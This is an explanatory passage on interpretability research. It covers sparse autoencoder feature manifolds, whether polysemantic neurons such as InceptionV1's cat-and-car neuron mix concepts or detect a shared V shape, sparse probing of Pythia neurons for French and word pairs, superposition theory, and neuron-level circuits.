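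These results also raise doubts about the search that found the weekday circle. Neurons that tile neighbouring parts of a shape need not have similar decoder directions, and the directions of neurons that capture the shape may even be perpendicular. In a small test with three neurons each for days, colours and temperature, similarity between decoder directions failed to group the neurons correctly, and measures of which neurons were active together did better. Engels and colleagues had wondered whether their clustering was too weak, since they found few curved features they could interpret.

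### What happens as the SAE grows

A larger SAE could use its extra neurons to find rarer concepts or to tile common ones more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why training might favour finer tiling. Suppose a curved feature occurs in one input in 100, and another neuron would lower the loss on those inputs by 0.001. That neuron would lower the average loss by 0.00001. A neuron for a new feature that occurs in one input in a million would lower the average loss by only 0.000001, even if it lowered the loss on those inputs by 1. In this example, training would favour finer tiling because it reduces the average loss ten times as much.

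In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature with n neurons is proportional to n^(−β). A small β means that each extra neuron brings only a slight improvement, but that improvements continue for a long time. If β is smaller than α, an SAE with N neurons finds a number of features proportional to

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many neurons finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single common curved feature used up so many of an SAE's 100 million neurons that the SAE found only 3 million features.

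Real SAEs may avoid this. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on perfect circles, the loss kept falling as they added dozens of neurons. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the improvement stopped at about two neurons per dimension, or four for a circle. Those four neurons probably represent the positive and negative directions along two axes. The weekday cone also varies in this way, which makes runaway tiling less likely. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows α or β for real models.

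### Whether the circle is one feature

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into simpler parts that either vary independently, as they suggest latitude and longitude do, or never occur together, like breeds of dog. On this view, the weekday circle is a single two-dimensional feature.

This definition works badly for seven exact points. A straight line through any two days contains two-sevenths of the data, and those two days never occur at the same word as the other five, so the formula for parts that never occur together would count this as a split if read literally. Real data rarely satisfy the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility instead. One measure is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. This share is lower for the weekday group than for typical groups, but how low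 it must be is a matter of judgement.

Another objection is that many one-dimensional features could form the same circle. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of words that appear together in Wikipedia text. The 12 months formed a circle, because the network can use one word as evidence for related ones. As the researchers gave the network more room, the months moved towards 12 perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared. On this account, each month is its own feature, and the circle results from how the network saves space.

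Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of irreducibility is purely statistical, so a feature can meet it without the model using it. The intervention is the best evidence that Mistral and Llama do use the plane, since changing two coordinates was enough to change which day they used. However, the intervention would have the same effect if the models treated the plane as seven separate regions rather than as a circle.

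Some critics of an earlier draft objected to calling the circle non-linear, because it lies in a flat plane and the activations can still be a sum of such features. Engels and colleagues agreed. Their title includes the word "One-Dimensionally" because they reject only the claim that every feature lies along a single line.

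## Image-model neurons that respond to both cats and cars

Whether the weekdays form one feature or seven depends partly on what a researcher counts as one feature. The same problem affects a much older example, neuron 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described this neuron as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes that description. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual view that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no feature that would explain the response. In October 2026, Cammarata announced that cats and cars do share such a feature.

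### Matching neurons to labelled regions

An image model applies the same weights at many positions across an image, so one neuron produces a coarse grid of activations, called its activation map. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared these maps with about 60,000 images that had labels for more than 1,000 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron, they chose a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded across the whole collection. They then enlarged each map to the size of its image, kept the area above the threshold and compared this area with the labelled area for each concept. The score is the intersection over union, added up over all the images:

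IoU = area in both / area in either.

Suppose a neuron marks 600 pixels, cats cover 2,000, and 500 pixels are in both. The IoU is 500/(600 + 2,000 − 500), or 0.24. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This is a low bar, equivalent to an F1 of 0.08, since F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU). The bar is low partly because the activation threshold is strict. If cats covered 5% of all pixels and a neuron marked only 0.5% of all pixels, its IoU could not exceed 0.10, even if every marked pixel was on a cat.

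One of the networks tested was AlexNet, an early image model, in a version trained to recognise places. Its last convolutional layer has 256 neurons. Human raters agreed on a description for 194 of them and accepted Network Dissection's label for 71% of those, or about 138 neurons, a little over half the layer.

The method gave each neuron only its best-scoring label. A neuron that responded equally to cats and cars would therefore have appeared in the results as a cat neuron or a car neuron.

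### Rotating the axes

A neuron is one direction in the space of a layer's activations, and researchers can score any other direction the same way, using a weighted sum of the neurons. If most directions matched some concept, a match with a neuron would mean little. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the axes of the AlexNet layer, so each new axis mixed all 256 neurons. The rotation loses no information, because a network that reversed it in the next step would classify every image as before. But the number of different concepts with a matching axis fell by 80%.

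For example, suppose one neuron detects cats and another detects cars, so that a cat produces the activations (1, 0) and a car produces (0, 1). After a rotation of 45 degrees, the first new axis has a value of 0.71 for both, so a neuron on that axis responds equally to cats and cars.

Neurons thus match human concepts far more often than random directions do, but carefully chosen directions might still do better than neurons.

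### Several neurons for one concept, several concepts for one neuron

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used labels to choose such directions. For each concept, they trained one weight per neuron and predicted whether the concept was present at a position in the image from

σ(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …),

where m₁ is 1 if the first neuron is above its threshold at that position and 0 otherwise, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. For most concepts, a combination outperformed the best single neuron, and the same neuron often contributed to several concepts.

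Unlike a neuron group, a weighted combination can treat a neuron's activity as evidence against a concept. Suppose the cat-and-car neuron has a weight of 2 and a wheel neuron has a weight of −3. A cat's face scores 2, while the front of a car with visible wheels scores −1, so the combination detects cats but not these cars. Like the coati neuron, the combination is a linear probe, not a neuron already in the network.

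*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes single neurons with combinations of concepts. The search starts from single labels and extends the best descriptions one label at a time with "and", "or" and "not", which can produce descriptions such as "(water or river) and not blue". In the last convolutional layer of a model that recognises places, descriptions with up to ten labels raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. These values are equivalent to F1 scores of 0.11 and 0.18, so even the long descriptions fitted loosely. Mu and Andreas also inspected a sample of neurons by hand. About two thirds seemed to have a coherent meaning, and the rest seemed to mix unrelated ones.

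An "or" in such a description can mean that the neuron mixes two things or that it detects one thing missing from the list of labels. If the cat-and-car neuron marks 100 units of area, with 40 on cats, 40 on cars and 20 on other things, and cats and cars each cover 100 units in the whole collection, then the label "cat" has an IoU of 0.25 and "cat or car" has 0.36. A "V shape" label covering 110 units, 95 of which the neuron marks, would have an IoU of 0.83. Neither study had a category of labels for shapes, so the search would have stopped at "cat or car" in either case.

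More recent work has instead combined neurons and then looked for a single description of the result. Zhang and colleagues did this with pairs of SAE neurons for Gemma-2-2B. Short written rules described 31% of the sets of tokens that activated both neurons with an F1 above 0.7, but only 1–4% of the sets that activated one neuron and not the other. For example, one neuron responds to forms of "add" and another to verbs about sorting, and both are active on "add", "insert" and "delete". A rule described this intersection with an F1 of 0.94. Other intersections had no apparent meaning, even though their neurons were active together unusually often.

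### The evidence for a mixture

If a neuron mixes two unrelated features, other directions should separate them. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues looked for such directions in InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1. They took the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly and grouped them by their activations across all 2,048 neurons in the layer. They then averaged the activations in each group and scaled the result to a length of 1, which gave one direction per group.

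Neuron 35 responded to apples and sports scenes, and the method found a direction for each. It also found a group of net-like patterns but discarded it because it had fewer than five images. To check that the directions made sense to people, the researchers showed eight participants sets of images that each included one image from a different direction. The participants identified that image every time.

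The number of concepts found in a neuron depends on how far apart two groups must be to count as separate. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (O'Mahony, 2023) reports in its supplement that neuron 35 has two groups at distance settings of about 16 to 28 and more than two below 16. Neuron 1 has separate groups for scuba divers and other underwater scenes at one setting, but a single group at a higher one. Neuron 16 responds to many kinds of elliptical objects, and the researchers call it monosemantic. Someone who saw only a list of the objects' names might have thought it was as mixed as the cat-and-car neuron.

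In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared neurons with other directions on a larger scale. They scored each direction by the average similarity of the five images that activated it most. In an early layer of a ResNet50, directions from a clustering method scored higher than the 256 individual neurons. They chose an early layer because their similarity measure agreed best with human judgements there. In a related test, the directions' advantage was greatest when similarity meant having the same colour and smaller when it meant having the same object label, so the evidence is weaker for objects such as cats and cars.

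A more basic problem is that a neuron with a single meaning would also pass these tests. Suppose one neuron detects V shapes, a second fur and a third metal. A cat's face might produce the activations (3, 3, 0) and the front of a car (3, 0, 3). Clustering separates the cat from the car perfectly because of the second and third neurons, although the first detects only V shapes. The direction for cats also has a cosine similarity of 1 with the cat images, compared with 0.71 for the first neuron's direction. O'Mahony and colleagues report a similar advantage for their directions, but a direction averaged from a group of images will naturally be close to those images.

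*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) clusters the images that activate a neuron most strongly and scores how far they divide into distinct groups. The same objection applies to this clustering. The paper also swaps patches of images and measures the neuron's response, which is more useful for this dispute because it can show which part of a cat or a car affects the response.

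### The evidence for a V shape

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, rejects the mixture account he helped establish. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he recalls seeing the neuron's grid of images hundreds of times before asking what single thing they might show. His answer was a V shape, shared by a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

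Other images support him. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes the neuron as a detector of pointy objects that ignores snail shells and dobermanns. But dobermanns have wedge-shaped heads and often pointed ears, so "pointy" must be too broad a description.

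Cammarata reports more than a hundred such neurons in InceptionV1, each detecting one pose across cars, dogs and other objects. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

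### Telling the accounts apart

The two accounts agree about ordinary cat faces and car fronts. They differ on images that have only the V or only the object.

| Image | Prediction if the neuron mixes cats and cars | Prediction if it detects a V shape |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's face or car front with a visible V | Active | Active |
| Pool-table corner or V-shaped flame | Inactive | Active |
| Cat's face or car front with the V edited out | Active | Inactive |

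The pool tables and flames support the V shape over the mixture. Someone defending the mixture could add a feature for each of them, but could not have predicted those features from the cats and cars alone. The edited images would be a harder test for the V shape. The cat legs in the original description would be too, unless the legs that activate the neuron also form a V.

Both accounts could be partly right. Suppose the neuron's score is

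3 × V + 2 × cat + 2 × car − 2.5,

where each word stands for 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it is not. A plain V scores 0.5, a cat with a V scores 2.5, and a cat without one scores −0.5. The neuron is then active on every V and nothing else, yet its strongest images are all cats and cars. Now change the weights to 2 for the V and 3 for each object. A cat with a V still scores 2.5, but a plain V scores −0.5 and a cat without a V scores 0.5. This neuron is active on all cats and cars and on nothing else. Its strongest images would be the same as the first neuron's, so only the weaker activations can show which of the two a researcher is dealing with.

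Another test is to examine the neuron's inputs. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons by tracing which earlier parts of the network contribute to each of its features. If the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, mostly the same slanted edges should activate it for both cats and cars. If it detects a mixture of features, eyes and fur should activate it for cats, and headlights and windscreens for cars. Switching off the fur detectors would then weaken its response to cats but not to cars.

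Smaller networks could also help, because superposition is thought to arise from a shortage of neurons. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller ones represented broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, and did not combine unrelated things. But these versions had an improved architecture, so the result doesn't settle what the original neuron does.

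People are also good at finding patterns after the fact. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the V in about five seconds, after thousands of hours with the model. As a control, researchers could mix the images that most strongly activate two unrelated neurons and ask people what single thing they show. If the answers predicted which new images fit these mixtures as well as "V shape" does for the real neuron, finding a common description would not be evidence of a single concept.

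In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'*, the neuroscientist Binxu Wang warns that calling a brain cell a "cat neuron" can be misleading, because researchers choose the test images and may leave out what the cell responds to most. She and Carlos Ponce instead use the cell's own responses to guide an image generator. The same approach could produce images that strongly activate the InceptionV1 neuron but that nobody would have thought to test.

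### One meaning in whose vocabulary

Zhang and colleagues treat a neuron's activation region as a concept itself, so whether the neuron is polysemantic depends on the human concepts it is compared with. In their example, a neuron that activates for tigers and cars has two meanings for a person whose concepts include "tiger" and "car", but one for a person who has a name for the combined set.

If applied to every neuron, this reasoning would make them all monosemantic, because anyone can invent a name for whatever activates a neuron. A name is informative only if it lets people predict which new inputs will activate the neuron. "V shape" may pass that test, and it is an ordinary English phrase for a concept people already had, though researchers had not tried it.

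Sometimes a neuron's inputs seem unrelated because the observer lacks knowledge, rather than a word for what they share. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that responded to "pr", some Bengali text and seemingly random strings in web addresses. The strings were in Base64, a way of encoding data as text, and decoded to words with "pr". A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's value rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it has two unrelated meanings.

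The opposite mistake is to accept too loose a connection. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Each step is understandable, but the last phrase does not contain "iy", so no single letter pattern covers all three. He calls this recursive generalization and considers it much less worrying than an arbitrary mixture. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

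The definition affects how many neurons seem understandable. Hindustan Times reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The network is the same, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard or both. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the newer Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output, so a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two clean poles. He also says that the figure changes with how many weak activations he includes, and those activations would distinguish the two hypothetical neurons above.

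Some of a model's concepts may have no human counterpart. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for such concepts. As a first step, they taught a language model new words for concepts that people already have, including a word that controls the length of its answers.

Learning a concept from a machine is harder, but some evidence from chess suggests that people can do it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the activations of the chess program AlphaZero for directions that suited its own games better than games between people. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these directions, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind, but practice could explain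 some of the improvement because the study had so few players and no comparison group.

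## A neuron for French and the neurons for word pairs

The cat-and-car neuron belongs to an image model. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, and measured how many of a model's neurons it takes to recognise a feature of a text. A single neuron was enough to recognise French. Recognising a word pair such as "social security" took several neurons, each of which was also active on many unrelated pairs.

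### A probe with at most k neurons

An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every neuron in a layer, so its success doesn't show whether the information is in two neurons or 2,000. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons. With k = 1, it is a threshold on one neuron.

Choosing the neurons is again the hard part, since even in the study's smallest model, the 2,048 neurons in one layer can form 1.4 billion sets of three. One quick method takes each neuron's average activation on examples with the feature, subtracts its average on examples without it, and keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. A classifier then learns weights for those k neurons. The researchers compared this with several other methods, including an exact search that can find a provably best set given enough time.

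They tested seven models from the Pythia family, which have between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons, on more than 100 features. The features included the language of speeches in the European Parliament, the programming language of source code, parts of speech, and the occupations of people named in the text. The table shows the average F1, using the best layer for each combination of model and feature.

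| Method of choosing neurons | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Largest difference in averages | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Exact search, up to one minute | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

One well-chosen neuron gives most of the accuracy, and adding seven more raises it by only 0.06 or 0.07. As with the rule written for the letter b, the scores would probably be lower in ordinary text, because most features are rarer there than in these datasets. Here, 11% to 50% of the examples had the feature.

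The averages also hide some failures. Probes for false statements kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons, when they were 90% accurate. There was no small set of neurons for prefixes or suffixes either. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is because a token's initial representation already contains its spelling before these neurons process it.

Like Fong and Vedaldi's weighted combinations, a sparse probe adds up evidence from its neurons, so a second neuron can raise recall as well as precision. Suppose a model has one neuron for footballers, another for baseball players and so on. A probe for "athlete" improves with every added neuron, because each one covers a different part of the concept. A probe for "living female footballer" might instead improve by combining separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. In both cases, several neurons work better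 than one, even though each has a single clear meaning.

### Removing the French neuron

To find language neurons, the researchers averaged each neuron's activations over a whole passage and trained probes on the averages. This method could also have picked out a neuron that responded only to French nouns, so they then recorded activations on every token. The French neuron they found in the smallest model was active on French tokens in general and mostly inactive on other languages.

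They next set the neuron to zero on every token and measured the model's loss, which rises as its next-token predictions get worse. The loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while the loss on other languages hardly changed. So the neuron affects how the model processes French, which a probe alone could not have shown. In the largest model, removing one neuron of this kind raised the loss by only 0.2%. That model has more than 40 times as many neurons, so others may carry much of the same information.

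Such neurons may help a model interpret tokens that occur in several languages. One neuron in a mid-sized Pythia model is active on the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other programming languages, where it is also a command.

The French neuron is also active on French names in English sentences, so the label "French text" is only approximately right. Similarly, many of the neurons for programming languages are inactive on comments, which programmers write in ordinary English. Whether these cases count as errors depends on how the concept is defined, for example on whether "French" includes a French name in an English sentence.

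A rare second meaning would be even harder to rule out. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the data. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score much. Gurnee and colleagues therefore say only that the French neuron appears to have one meaning.

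### Many neurons for "social security"

The 21 word pairs in the study, such as "social security" and "prime factors", mean something different from their separate words. For each pair, the researchers collected 2,000 passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 that ended with a different first word followed by its second word. The probes used the activations at the last token.

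Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but when the researchers ran them on much more text, they were also active on a huge variety of other phrases. Neuron 111 in one layer of the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". On a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 examples would not guess that the neuron also responds to "prime factors".

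Several such neurons can still identify a pair if their other meanings differ. The numbers below are invented, but they show how this works.

| Word pair | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| prime factors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| credit card | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

No threshold on A, B or C alone isolates "social security", because each neuron has a higher activation on some other pair. But a new neuron that adds the three activations and has a bias of −7.5 is active only on "social security", so one flat boundary in the space of the three activations separates that pair from the rest. Treating A, B and C as a neuron group also works, since no other pair activates all three.

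Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons like this in one layer of a Pythia model. Each was active on "social security" and mostly inactive on pairs that shared only one of those words, but some unrelated phrases activated it more strongly than "social security" did. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

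The researchers tested whether the model represents each word pair with particular neurons or with an arbitrary mixture of all its neurons. They replaced the neurons with random mixtures and compared the 50 best mixtures with the 50 best neurons. The neurons predicted the word pairs better, so the pairs depend on particular neurons, even though those neurons have many other meanings.

### Why word pairs can share neurons

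When two features share a neuron, they interfere: one feature changes the activation that later layers use to detect the other. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In the first, only one of the features is present, and the network has to use other neurons to identify which. In the second, both are present, and their combined activation is hard to distinguish from a strong activation by one of them. The second kind is harder for a network to correct.

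Two different word pairs can never end at the same token, so they never cause the second kind. How often other features coincide depends on how often each occurs. Two independent features that each occur at one token in 1,000 coincide at one token in a million. If both are ten times rarer, they coincide 100 times less often, so rare features can share a neuron with little risk.

A dedicated neuron is more useful for French than for a word pair because French applies to every token of a French text. If the French neuron also responded to "prime factors" or to quotation marks, each occurrence in a French text would interfere with its signal for French. Identifying the language also improves the prediction of nearly every token in the text, whereas recognising "social security" helps with only a few.

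Recognising a word pair also takes fewer clues than recognising French. A neuron needs only two, the current word and the one before it. If each clue contributes 1 and the bias is −1, the neuron's activation is 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is. Recognising French requires many weak clues, so the score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a little interference could push it across a threshold.

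This account is a hypothesis. It led Gurnee and colleagues to expect neurons for whole contexts, so they looked for them. Shared neurons for word pairs were mostly in the early layers, and neurons for contexts were mostly in the middle layers. The argument does not guarantee that every broad context has its own neuron.

### Counting the combinations

Sharing lets a few neurons provide many labels. If each label is a different set of at most k neurons out of d, the number of labels is

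C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, k).

With 1,000 neurons, 1,000 concepts can each be labeled by a single neuron and another 499,500 by a pair, which makes 500,500. A million concepts would need a million neurons if each had its own, but only 1,414 if each could use at most two neurons, and 182 if each could use up to three.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this count is an upper limit for neuron groups. If two different concepts had the same set of neurons, they would have the same activation region, so the set could not match both exactly. Neurons may fall short of this limit because different sets of them can have the same region. Suppose three neurons receive the same number, x, and are active when x is above 1, 2 and 3 respectively. They form seven sets but have only three regions, because each set is active exactly when its neuron with the highest threshold is. A thousand neurons arranged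 like this would form 500,500 sets of one or two neurons but have only 1,000 regions.

Other sets have no region because their neurons are never active together. In a Top-K SAE, this is true of any set of more than k neurons. Even when a set has its own region, the count doesn't guarantee that the region matches a concept.

The limit does not apply to sparse probes, which can recognise different concepts by giving the same neurons different weights. It also does not account for several concepts being present at once. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 together stand for one concept, and neurons 3 and 4 for another. If both concepts are present, all four neurons are active, so the pairs 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4 are active too. If those pairs also stand for concepts, the neurons will wrongly indicate that those four concepts are present.

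### Superposition and its price

A researcher can find polysemanticity by studying a single neuron, but to show superposition, they have to count the features across a whole layer and find more features than neurons.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If a layer has two neurons and two features, but each neuron responds to a mixture of both, rotating the axes can give each feature its own axis. If the same layer has three features, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. A neuron may also only look polysemantic, as Cammarata argues about the neuron that responds to cats and cars.

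A single neuron can represent a feature even in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Together, the neurons represent 200 features, and the surrounding text shows which of a neuron's two features is present.

Nobody has counted all the features in a language model, but the researchers argue that they must outnumber its neurons, since they include common phrases and the names of people. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and the researchers think it probably knows of more people than that.

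Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, work out how much interference this causes. In their simplest example, two neurons represent three colours:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2).

A mixture is the sum of its colours, each multiplied by its strength. Red at full strength with green and blue at two thirds makes salmon pink, with activations (1/3, 0). Red alone at one third of full strength has the same activations, so the two can't be distinguished by their activations. White, which contains all three colours at full strength, has activations (0, 0), the same as black. If every mixture contains at most two of the colours, no two mixtures have the same activations.

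With more neurons, each feature still has a direction of length 1, and the activations are the sum of the directions of all features present. To read one feature, a new neuron uses that feature's direction as its weights. Its weighted sum is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, plus the overlap with every other feature present. For n features and d neurons, with n greater than d, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

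√[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))].

For the three colours, this minimum is 1/2. With 1,000 neurons, it is 0.030 for 10,000 features and only 0.031 for 100,000, so adding features hardly raises it. The number of features present at once is what limits the system.

Suppose every overlap is between −μ and μ, and k features are present. A missing feature can have a sum as high as kμ, and a present one can have a sum as low as 1 − (k − 1)μ. A threshold fits between them whenever

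(2k − 1)μ < 1.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 25 neurons and 50 features whose overlaps are all 1/7 or −1/7. The formula guarantees success with three features present. With four, the left side equals 1, so some sets of four could fail. Their example has six features present, yet a threshold of 6/7 picks out exactly those six because many of the positive and negative overlaps cancel.

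Such luck is normal when features occur independently. In the worst case, the number of features that can be present grows roughly with √d, so four times as many neurons allow only twice as many features. For random features in a good arrangement, it can grow with d/log n, so four times as many neurons allow about four times as many features. This faster growth leads to a better guarantee only with many more than 1,000 neurons. For 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features with overlaps of 0.03, the theorem for random features guarantees 90% success only when about five features are present on average, while the worst-case formula allows 17.

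Real features are rarely independent. For example, "social security" tends to occur near words about pensions. The theory also covers only features that are fully present or absent, and it assumes they are already known, so the network only has to store them. Neurons for word pairs must first detect the pair, and researchers understand superposition in that kind of computation less well.

Only one word pair is present at a time, so even two dimensions can hold any number of word-pair features, arranged around a circle like the days of the week. But the more points there are on the circle, the more precisely a neuron has to separate them. To have an activation of 1 on its own point and 0 on its neighbours, a neuron needs a bias of about −1.7 with seven points and about −506 with 100, along with much larger weights. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this combination of large weights and strongly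 negative biases in the Pythia models and found it mainly in the first quarter of the layers, where the word-pair neurons were. They acknowledge that something other than superposition might explain it.

### From single neurons to circuits

The Pythia models are small by current standards and come from one family. More recent work has tested whether a language model's own neurons are useful for tracing how it produces an answer. Researchers usually prefer SAEs for this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B using sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does" instead of "do". It looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that is responsible for this choice.

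To select neurons, they compared each sentence with one that required the other form of the verb. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation by an estimate of how strongly the model's preference depends on that neuron. They then kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average activations.

Suppose the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, and this preference falls to 0 when every neuron is set to its average activation. If the preference is 3.8 points when only the circuit's neurons work normally and the rest stay at their averages, the circuit has a faithfulness of 3.8/4, or 0.95. A second test sets only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should almost eliminate the preference. A circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect results on both tests, which made neurons about as efficient as SAE features.

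Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they represented the original network with the outputs of a layer, which mix its neurons together, when they should have used the neurons themselves. Circuits made from these outputs were about 100 times as large as circuits made from the neurons. The activation rule acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons during training, but no such rule acts on the mixed outputs.

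A circuit of 200 neurons can control the choice of verb without any of them representing "plural subject". The result shows that few neurons matter for this task, but each could still be active on many unrelated texts. On questions about which city is the capital of a state, small sets of neurons did have a clear role, such as linking a city to its state. Changing their activations changed the model's answer.

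### Different meanings at different strengths

A neuron with several meanings might activate at a different strength for each. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues tested this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) on several language models, including Llama 3.2 3B, using news articles, film reviews and other labelled texts. For each concept, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations and assigned the concept a range around the mean. In one Llama neuron, articles about computer chips produced typical activations for technology news. Articles near the top of the range mixed technology with business, and some near the bottom mixed it with sport.

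Isolating a range of activations takes two ReLU neurons, as does isolating a four-star rating from three and five stars. The ranges of different concepts must also be far enough apart. If two concepts have normally distributed activations with equal standard deviations, a range of one standard deviation on each side of the first mean includes 68% of the first concept's activations. The range also includes about 2% of the second concept's activations if the means are three standard deviations apart, and 48% if they are one standard deviation apart.

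Haider and colleagues found limited overlap in the neurons most active for a concept, but much more in other neurons and in early layers. Suppressing a concept by changing only the activations in its range damaged other concepts less than switching off whole neurons did, by up to 25 percentage points (up to 14 in Llama). *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports a less favourable result, that a neuron's concepts overlap across its whole activation range and become easier to distinguish only as activation increases.

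Haider and colleagues also use "neuron" differently from Gurnee's group. Their neurons are positions in the list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next, and these have no activation rule of their own. That makes it less surprising to find several concepts in one of them than in one of the neurons Gurnee's group studied.

### Single-concept neurons in a model for tables

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, searched for single-concept neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it hospital emergency records and used diagnostic codes as the concepts. They had 2,304 neurons to search across its 12 layers, where a neuron is again one position in a layer's output.

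For each code, they ranked the neurons by how much information their activations gave about it. A neuron's surprisal for a code is −log p, where p is the share of neurons that are at least as informative, so the best of the 2,304 neurons has a surprisal of −log(1/2,304), or 7.74. A neuron's selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by its total surprisal for all the codes. A neuron that stood out for only one code would have a selectivity close to 1 for that code.

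The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations. With a surprisal of 6.13, it was only the fifth most informative neuron for that code. In the task of predicting a critical outcome, the most informative neuron for transport accidents had a selectivity of 0.30. The best combinations of surprisal and selectivity were statistically significant in two of the four prediction tasks, and Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no true grandmother cells. Even a selectivity of 1 would have shown only that the neuron didn't stand out for any of the other codes they tested.
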